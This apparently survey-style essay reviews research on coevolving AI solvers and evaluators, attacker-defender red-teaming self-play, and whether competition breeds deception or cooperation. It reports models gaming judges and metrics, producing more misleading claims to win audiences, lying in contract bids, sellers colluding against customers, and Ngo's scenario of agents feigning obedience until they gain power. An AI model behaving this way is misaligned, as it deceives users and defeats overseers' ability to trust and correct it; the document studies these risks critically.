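After using the same amount of computation, the two searches had found about equally good coders. After that, the baseline found nothing better, while the Red Queen version kept improving. One reason may be that the coder and the reviewer share much of their code, and 83% of accepted edits changed shared parts.

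The coding result is good evidence that an additional evaluator can help, but weaker evidence that the evaluator needs to evolve. Both searches used software tests to judge the coder, and the Red Queen version also used the reviewer's verdicts. A search with a reviewer that never changed would separate the two effects. The result also seems to come from only one search of each kind. This is common: Chen and colleagues found that only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns.

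### A reviewer that preferred AI-written papers

No software test can establish whether a scientific paper is good, so Iacob and colleagues evolved writers together with reviewers, and anchored the reviewers to past decisions to accept or reject papers. The reviewer from the baseline search predicted those decisions well, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Writers that evolve against such a reviewer can benefit from its leniency without writing better papers.

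To correct this, the Red Queen version keeps the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer accepted. In the next epoch, new reviewers gain fitness by rejecting those papers as well as by matching the known decisions. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the anchor data and 29% to 31% of the papers by the evolved writers. It agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did.

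Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the new reviewer is fair. If the AI-written papers were worse on average, a fair reviewer would accept fewer of them. The method also treats every paper in the pool as one to reject, although no person had read any of them. This creates pressure against AI-written work, which happened to offset the reviewer's earlier preference for it.

The writers improved by the standards of AI reviewers. Four reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of the baseline writer's papers and 40.5% of the best evolved writer's. One of the four came from the same evolutionary process as that writer, but the gap is similar without it (25.7% and 43.7%). The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another 5%, so it is hard to say what the writer got better at.

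The results for mathematical proofs depend more on the choice of graders. On a scale from 0 to 7, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 and a prover designed by people averaged 4.07, but Chen and colleagues point out that the grading panel included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the human design's 4.08 but still above the 3.60 of the baseline search's prover.

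### Building a metric from ten examples

The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs a fairly large set of known verdicts, but *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with ten. The system evolves both a collection of skills that an agent uses to do its work and a metric for judging that work. The metric is made up of small detectors that each look for one kind of flaw. Selection favors metrics that agree with the ten reference examples and with the consensus on unlabeled outputs.

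Ten examples are easy to match by luck. A metric that is right three quarters of the time has a 5.6% chance of getting all ten right, so a search through a hundred such metrics would find about six that do. This is one reason for the system's other safeguard, a second anchor that the evolving metric never reads and that is used only to check it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on writing code, database queries and reports. Skills evolved under the homemade metric produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same process produced with correct answers or the best available rubric.

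When the researchers removed the protections around the anchor, the metric stopped detecting anything useful. Even with the protections, coevolution did not prevent gaming, and some skills evolved to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge outside the coevolutionary process detected this, and the researchers repaired the metric by adding one detector. After the repair, a judge with information about the task preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

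### Attackers and defenders

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, applies self-play to safety. In its method, Self-RedTeam, an attacker learns to write requests that draw out harmful answers while a defender learns to answer them safely. The study reports that this finds a wider variety of attacks and makes the defender more robust to hostile requests.

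The theoretical argument for this approach comes from zero-sum games. Let H(a,d) be the rate of harmful answers when attacker a faces defender d. The attacker tries to raise it and the defender to lower it, so at a Nash equilibrium (a\*, d\*)

$$H(a,d^*) \le H(a^*,d^*) \le H(a^*,d) \quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } d$$

If some defender always answers safely, substituting it for d makes the right-hand side zero. The left-hand side must then be zero for every attacker a, so the equilibrium defender d\* answers every possible attack safely.

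The proof takes only two steps because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and a failure to find further successful attacks doesn't show that it has. Defended versions of KataGo beat the adversaries they had trained against but still lost to new ones. The guarantee also covers only attacks that the attacker could in principle produce. Finally, the proof assumes that H measures real harm. If a model judges the answers, the equilibrium guarantees only that this judge will find nothing wrong.

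A defender that refuses every request would also satisfy the inequality, so the argument doesn't guarantee a useful model. To select for one, the designer has to reward helpful answers to harmless requests as well.

Zong and colleagues describe several variations that resemble older coevolutionary methods. One replays past failures so the defender doesn't forget how to handle them, as a hall of fame would. Another trains the defender against a diverse population of attackers. A third makes attacks stop working once found, which pushes the attacker to look for new kinds instead of repeating a few. The results in *GPT-Red* also support training against attackers that keep learning.

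### Can both sides drift together?

The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), an account of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, recommends automatically improving the evaluation of any self-improving system, so that the evaluation keeps up with the system's abilities. A system can exploit a fixed evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics project in which the evaluator counted a reach as successful if it ended within a certain distance of the target. The agent learned to stop exactly at that distance, and the robot never completed its main task in 123 rounds. In *DUET* (2026), Gao, Pal and colleagues updated a solver and its grader in turn, which consistently beat training with a fixed grader on four benchmarks.

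But an evaluator can also evolve to suit the solver. If selection favors grading rubrics under which solvers score well, the rubrics may simply become easier to satisfy, which would resemble the collusion in Tron. *DecoEvo* (2026) therefore separates the choice of rubric from the solver's score.

The two sides can go wrong without colluding, because they may share the same errors from the start. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained language models on school mathematics problems, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each answer but no reference solution, and the models answered without much reasoning. Self-play selected for answers that looked right to the judge. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

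Using several judges did not solve the problem. Zhou tested the wrong answers on models from three different families, and 55% still passed all three. About 74% of all the answers were wrong but had passed the original judge. If the three judges accepted 55% of these and all the correct answers, the model's measured success rate would be about 61%, three times its true value.

Zhou also gives a limit on how much a solver can gain by fooling the judge. The judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so the acceptance rate can exceed the accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain only five percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can gain eighty, so judges are most exploitable on tasks that the solver finds hard. Zhou prevented false acceptances by keeping the displayed answer from influencing the judge's verdict. This should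 work best for problems with a definite answer that the judge can find independently, and a scientific paper has no such answer.

These results show that an evaluator can evolve and still be gamed. R-Zero's setter and solver both changed in every round, yet the questions became less valid and the solver eventually got worse. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *ANCHOR* that losses of ability and safety can accumulate when a system generates its own tasks and verdicts. Their remedy is a separate language model that supervises several stages of the process, but Zhou's results suggest that a second model may accept many of the same errors.

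Progress curves can't rule out joint drift either. Zong and colleagues combined the curves from many coevolving systems and found that gains usually shrink as training continues. They left out systems that never improved, so their average can't show how often the approach fails. They recommend testing candidates against past partners and using evaluators not used in training. Chen and colleagues add that new test problems are not enough if the grader shares the errors of the judge used in training. Of the 90 studies they examined, 60% tested systems on tasks not used in selection, but that figure doesn't show how many used an independent grader.

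An anchor limits drift only for the kinds of work it contains. The lenient paper reviewer matched the known decisions better than its replacement, but those decisions did little to predict how it would treat papers from an evolving writer. As writers change, their papers may become less like the ones in the anchor. People would then need to judge some of the new papers to check the reviewer, and Iacob and colleagues did not show any of the papers their system wrote to human reviewers.

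## Does competition select for deception or for cooperation?

In Zhou's experiment, self-play selected for wrong answers that convinced the judge, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model. Some researchers worry more broadly that competition between capable agents will select for deception and a desire for power, whatever the contest is about. But competitors can also gain by cooperating, and experiments have produced both deception and cooperation.

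### Skills and motives that nobody rewarded

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that there is reason for concern in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). Self-play worked well in Go because a program always faced opponents of a suitable difficulty. Ngo thinks developers could extend this idea to large simulated worlds with many agents. Such training could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

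Suppose the agents in such a world earn rewards only for gathering virtual food. To get more than their rivals, they might work out the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developers would care much more about those skills than about the food, but food is easier to measure and reward. Much of the pressure on the agents would then come from other agents, and the reward would mainly give them something to compete for. If so, developers can't make the agents safe just by choosing a harmless reward. The hide-and-seek players fit this part of the argument, since they built shelters and exploited errors in the simulator without earning points for either.

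In a later essay, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo finds it plausible that competition between people drove the evolution of many of their deceptive, manipulative and power-hungry traits. AGI that developed through similar competition might have these traits too, while AGI trained to answer questions might be safer. Ngo presents these claims as worth investigating and does not endorse all of them as stated.

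Developers could penalize bad behavior, but Ngo points out that it is unclear what good behavior would be in a simulated world whose tasks have little to do with real ones. They could also train the agents on real tasks afterwards, but Ngo doubts that a short period of extra training would change motives that a much longer one had built up. For example, an agent that has learned to amass resources might then be trained to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It might lose the goal of amassing resources, or it might keep the goal and work out that the best way to achieve it is to appear obedient until it has more power. Its behavior during training would look the same in both cases. Ngo considers pretended obedience more likely because it takes only one more inference, whereas losing the goal means undoing what long training had reinforced. This is the most speculative step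 in the argument, since it assumes that the agent has a lasting goal and can reason about its own situation.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward usually translates the designer's aim directly. In an open-ended system, which keeps producing new kinds of behavior, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful, so it gives the designer less control. For example, evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence along with desires such as hunger, which once helped people survive and now often leads to obesity.

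Ecoffet and colleagues think the gap between a system's aims and what it was selected for can be good as well as bad. People use their evolved ability to reason to pursue justice and knowledge, and would lose most of what they value if they cared only about reproducing. An AI might likewise develop better aims than its training rewarded, but nobody knows how to ensure that. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes the same problem in newer systems and adds that guidance which works early on may stop working later.

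In a recent experiment, selection changed a trait that carried no reward or penalty, and the agents could not have planned for it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to twenty agents, all running the same language model with different system prompts. In one version, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the initial average, would go bankrupt in its fifth round, and its prompt would be replaced with an altered copy of a more profitable agent's prompt. The agents knew nothing about the payments or the bankruptcies.

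After 25 rounds, average length had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10%. In a control without payments, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though not statistically significantly. Rewriting the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse. Prompts that reduced written working saved money but led to more mistakes. This supports Ngo's claim that a simple reward can have side effects, but the side effect came from how the model does arithmetic, not from anything the agents did to one another.

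### Could the environment teach obedience?

Ngo proposes shaping agents' motives during the long period of competitive training instead of correcting them afterwards. Humans, or characters that represent them, would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. They might even include things that people would never want in the real world, because the aim is to teach the agents to follow instructions rather than to do particular tasks.

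One reader of *Multi-agent safety* imagined telling the agents to jump and automatically selecting those that stay off the ground longest, which could produce agents that climb trees or leap off cliffs. The reader also noted that if agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favor agents that ignore any instruction that doesn't sound exactly like the usual human ones.

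Another reader used Ngo's example of the company to argue against the proposal. If agents already want to survive and gather resources, they need only one more inference to learn to obey as a means to those ends. Ngo shared this concern but hoped that starting obedience training early would help. It might begin 20% of the way through, with training on real tasks beginning at 99%. The idea depends on agents that obey in the simulation also obeying in the real world, and neither Ngo nor the readers had an experiment to test whether they would.

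### Robots that hid their food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested a simpler form of the worry, in which competitors reveal something useful by accident, in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They simulated 1,000 robots in groups of ten. Each group had a three-metre square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could distinguish them only when it was very close. It gained a point for each unit of time near food and lost one for each unit near poison. Only eight robots could feed at once. The robots could also emit blue light without losing points, and others could see it from a distance. The best 20% became the parents of the next generation, and the researchers ran the 500-generation experiment 20 times.

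At first, the robots flashed blue at random. Once they had learned to find food and stay there, more of the blue light came from around the food, so it showed others where to go. To measure how much it revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. If p_q is the share of time that the food lay in the quarter with rank q, the information in the light is

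$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

The value of I is 0 if the light gives no clue and 1 if it always reveals the food's direction. If the food is in the brightest quarter half of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other three, I is about 0.10.

In the experiment, the value of I peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then dropped sharply over the next 30 generations as robots flashed less, especially near food. Suppression was still incomplete in the last ten generations, when 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food but 11.2% did so more than half of the time.

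Mitri and colleagues explain this by a loss of selection pressure. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that flashed near food attracted fewer rivals and was at less of a disadvantage. Selection against flashing was then weak enough for mutation to maintain some of it. In support, they found that the pressure to hide light was higher when robots were more attracted to it, although the correlation was weak and significant in only 11 of the 20 repetitions. Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through cut flashing near food from 12% to 8% of the time. But the total information stayed about the same, because the robots also became better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

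Hiding a light is concealment, which is milder than sending a false signal. Some of the same researchers had observed false signals in an earlier experiment with a similar arena, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). They varied whether the ten robots in a group were unrelated or genetically identical, and whether selection favored the best individuals or the best groups:

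| | Unrelated robots | Identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection of the best individuals** | Misleading signals; groups did worse than groups without lights | Useful signals; groups did better than groups without lights |
| **Selection of the best groups** | Useful signals; groups did better than groups without lights | Useful signals; groups did better than groups without lights |

Where the signals were misleading, robots flashed when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 repetitions other robots still tended to approach the light. They had probably evolved to do so early on, when blue light was a good guide to food, and the false signals exploited that response. Where the signals were useful, robots either flashed near food and approached the light, or flashed near poison and avoided the light. The contest, the bodies and the lights were the same throughout, so competition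 for food did not by itself make the robots deceptive.

These results are relevant to an exchange about *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. One reader objected to Ngo's account of deception that honesty also arose in competition between people. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited from ways to make promises credible or put liars at a disadvantage, and that AI systems dealing with people might face no such pressure. The discussion then turned to kinship and an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In the example, a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the rescuer's own, the child has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, so on average the gene gains five copies for each one it loses. For a first cousin, the ratio is 1.25 to 1, and for a first cousin's child, the gene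 loses more copies than it gains.

More generally, Hamilton's rule says that helping spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the other and c is the cost to the helper. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that altruism in simulated robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits, as the rule implies. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* similarly reports that honest signalling in living bacteria partly broke down when relatedness was lower.

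Copies of one language model will not necessarily be honest with each other, because relatedness matters only for the part that selection changes. The agents in the simulated market shared all their weights, but selection acted on their prompts, so two agents with unrelated prompts were competitors like any others.

### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for deception in language models that compete for approval. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different biography, commented on the drafts and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write drafts like the majority's choice. In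 the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the comments.

After training, each model competed against its original version on new items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for false or misleading claims:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Texts with such claims, before | Texts with such claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
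| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't include the material. The share of campaign statements with populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

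The percentages in the study's summary make the harms look larger than they are. Qwen's disinformation on social media clearly increased, but the reported 188.6% rise is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14% rise in Llama's deceptive marketing is three more sales pitches in 1,024, which is less than GPT-4o's counts varied when it checked the original model three times.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again, but disinformation in election texts did not change on average. The gains in appeal seem real, since human volunteers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

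This experiment is coevolution only in a limited sense. A draft succeeded by beating a rival draft from the same model, as in self-play, but the training made a single pass through the examples, so writers did not have to respond to each other's new tactics. The audience never changed either, so customers did not learn from bad purchases. The experiment mainly shows adaptation to a fixed audience that could not check the facts. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise fabrication.

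*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when language models bid for contracts. The client could not check what bidders said about their abilities. Bidders revised their own instructions after seeing how a session went, and some then won more often while making more false claims. With explicit permission to deceive, one model's success rate rose from 12% to 56%. But each bidder revised its instructions only once, and the models made at least one false claim in over 80% of sessions before any revision. The experiment therefore shows that deception became more effective, but not that competition created it. Testing for evolutionary stability would also require checking whether a few honest bidders could invade a population of deceptive ones.

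### How reciprocity spreads

In the prisoner's dilemma under the replicator equation, defectors took over because players had no way to respond to what others had done. Repeated meetings can change this. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved strategies for games of 151 moves between the same two players. Each strategy was a list of 70 genes, 64 of which gave the move to make after each possible history of the last three rounds. The other six supplied an imaginary three-round history so that the strategy could choose its first moves.

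Axelrod first tested populations of twenty strategies against eight fixed opponents, chosen to represent the entries in an earlier tournament. The winner of that tournament was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Most of the evolved strategies behaved very much like it. But in 11 of 40 runs, the evolved strategies did substantially better by defecting at the start and using the other player's reaction to identify one opponent they could exploit. Axelrod points out that this approach would become less successful if the opponents could change, because the exploited type would become rarer.

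In ten further runs, the strategies played only one another. Cooperation declined at first, because defecting is the best response to players who ignore their opponent's moves. After about ten or twenty generations, some players began to reciprocate cooperation. They did very well with each other and lost little to defectors, so they spread, and average scores rose.

A short calculation shows why a few reciprocators can be enough. Take the earlier payoffs of 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. If a share q of the population plays tit for tat, everyone else always defects and each game has n rounds, the expected totals are

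$$\text{tit for tat: } 3nq + (n-1)(1-q), \qquad \text{defector: } (n+4)q + n(1-q)$$

In games of more than two rounds, tit for tat does better than defection when its share of the population, q, is above 1/(2n − 3), where n is the number of rounds. That threshold is a third of the population with three rounds, about 6% with ten, and a third of one percent with 151. A single reciprocator among defectors still does slightly worse than they do, so it needs at least one other reciprocator to play with.

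The first pair of reciprocating partners can be hard to evolve. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated pairs of robots that gathered food and sometimes got stuck. A robot could free its partner by staying beside it, but this left less time to gather food. Pairs stayed together throughout a test, and each robot had an input that recorded how often its partner had helped. Identical robots evolved to help each other, but in ten runs of 2,000 generations, unrelated robots did not evolve reciprocity.

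The researchers then bred reciprocating robots by rewarding reciprocity directly. When they added an average of one such robot to the population per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. It could survive once it existed, but a selfish robot needed at least 15 mutations to become an efficient reciprocator, and the intermediate stages did badly. Some robots, for example, were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat. In Axelrod's experiment, by contrast, changing a few of the 70 genes could produce a useful form of reciprocity. Language models may also start close to reciprocity, since they have learned from human writing about bargains, favors and revenge.

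### Cooperation from varied co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that variety among co-players can also lead to cooperation. They trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each learner played half of its games with another learner and half with a random fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of co-player it had. Each of two training methods led to cooperation between learners.

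The learners ended up defecting when the researchers told them who their co-player was. They also defected when they trained only with another learner, but that version also left out some preliminary training on random strategies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having varied co-players.

Weis and colleagues traced the mechanism step by step:

1. A learner that met many fixed strategies learned to work out what its co-player was doing and to adapt during the game.
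2. They froze this learner and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion: it got the other to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself.
3. They then trained two extortionate players against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

An agent that adapts to others gives them a reason to influence it. If it knows from the start who they are, it has less need to adapt during the game, and they lose this influence. The agents in this experiment cooperated because each put self-interested pressure on the other, so they may not cooperate with a co-player that can't exert any pressure.

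Studies with language models report compatible results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained agents with a method that accounts for the co-player's learning. These agents cooperated with cooperators, including copies of themselves, and defected against agents that always defected. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of agents with ordinary training ended up defecting against each other, while training an agent to influence its co-player could benefit both. Both studies used small games with a few clear moves, and the results depended on the training method.

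The outcome also depends on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-performing half of each generation of agents advised the next on how to play a repeated donation game. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. When *CoopEval* (2026) applied replicator dynamics to a mixed population of language models, the share of models that occasionally defected shrank.

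### When does a lie pay?

Suppose a lie improves a candidate's result by g if nobody notices, exposure costs it l, and the chance of exposure is d. Selection favors lying when

$$(1-d)\,g > d\,l, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If an unexposed lie gains 5 points and an exposed one loses 20, lying raises the expected score as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. Repeated meetings lower this threshold, because a victim can refuse to cooperate in later rounds. If an exposed lie then loses 95 points, the threshold falls to 5%. Among relatives, part of the victim's loss also counts against the liar's gain. El and Zou's models were unlikely to be exposed, since the audience saw only the two texts and chose once. The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favorable to honesty, because each player sees exactly what the other did.

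The chance that a lie is exposed also depends on the victim. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a customer's initial trust had little effect on how often a company's agent lied, but higher trust made the lies harder to detect and more likely to succeed. Training that favored the company did not significantly increase lying, while training towards honesty reduced it. The experiments covered only a few models, but they suggest that a competitive incentive doesn't always produce more lies, and that whoever judges the results can select for honesty directly.

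Selection for cooperation doesn't necessarily protect the people who rely on such agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, which strategies spread depends only on the two players' payoffs, not on how anyone else is affected. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian in which two competing sellers cooperated at their customers' expense, using strategic advice from a language model to coordinate their prices.
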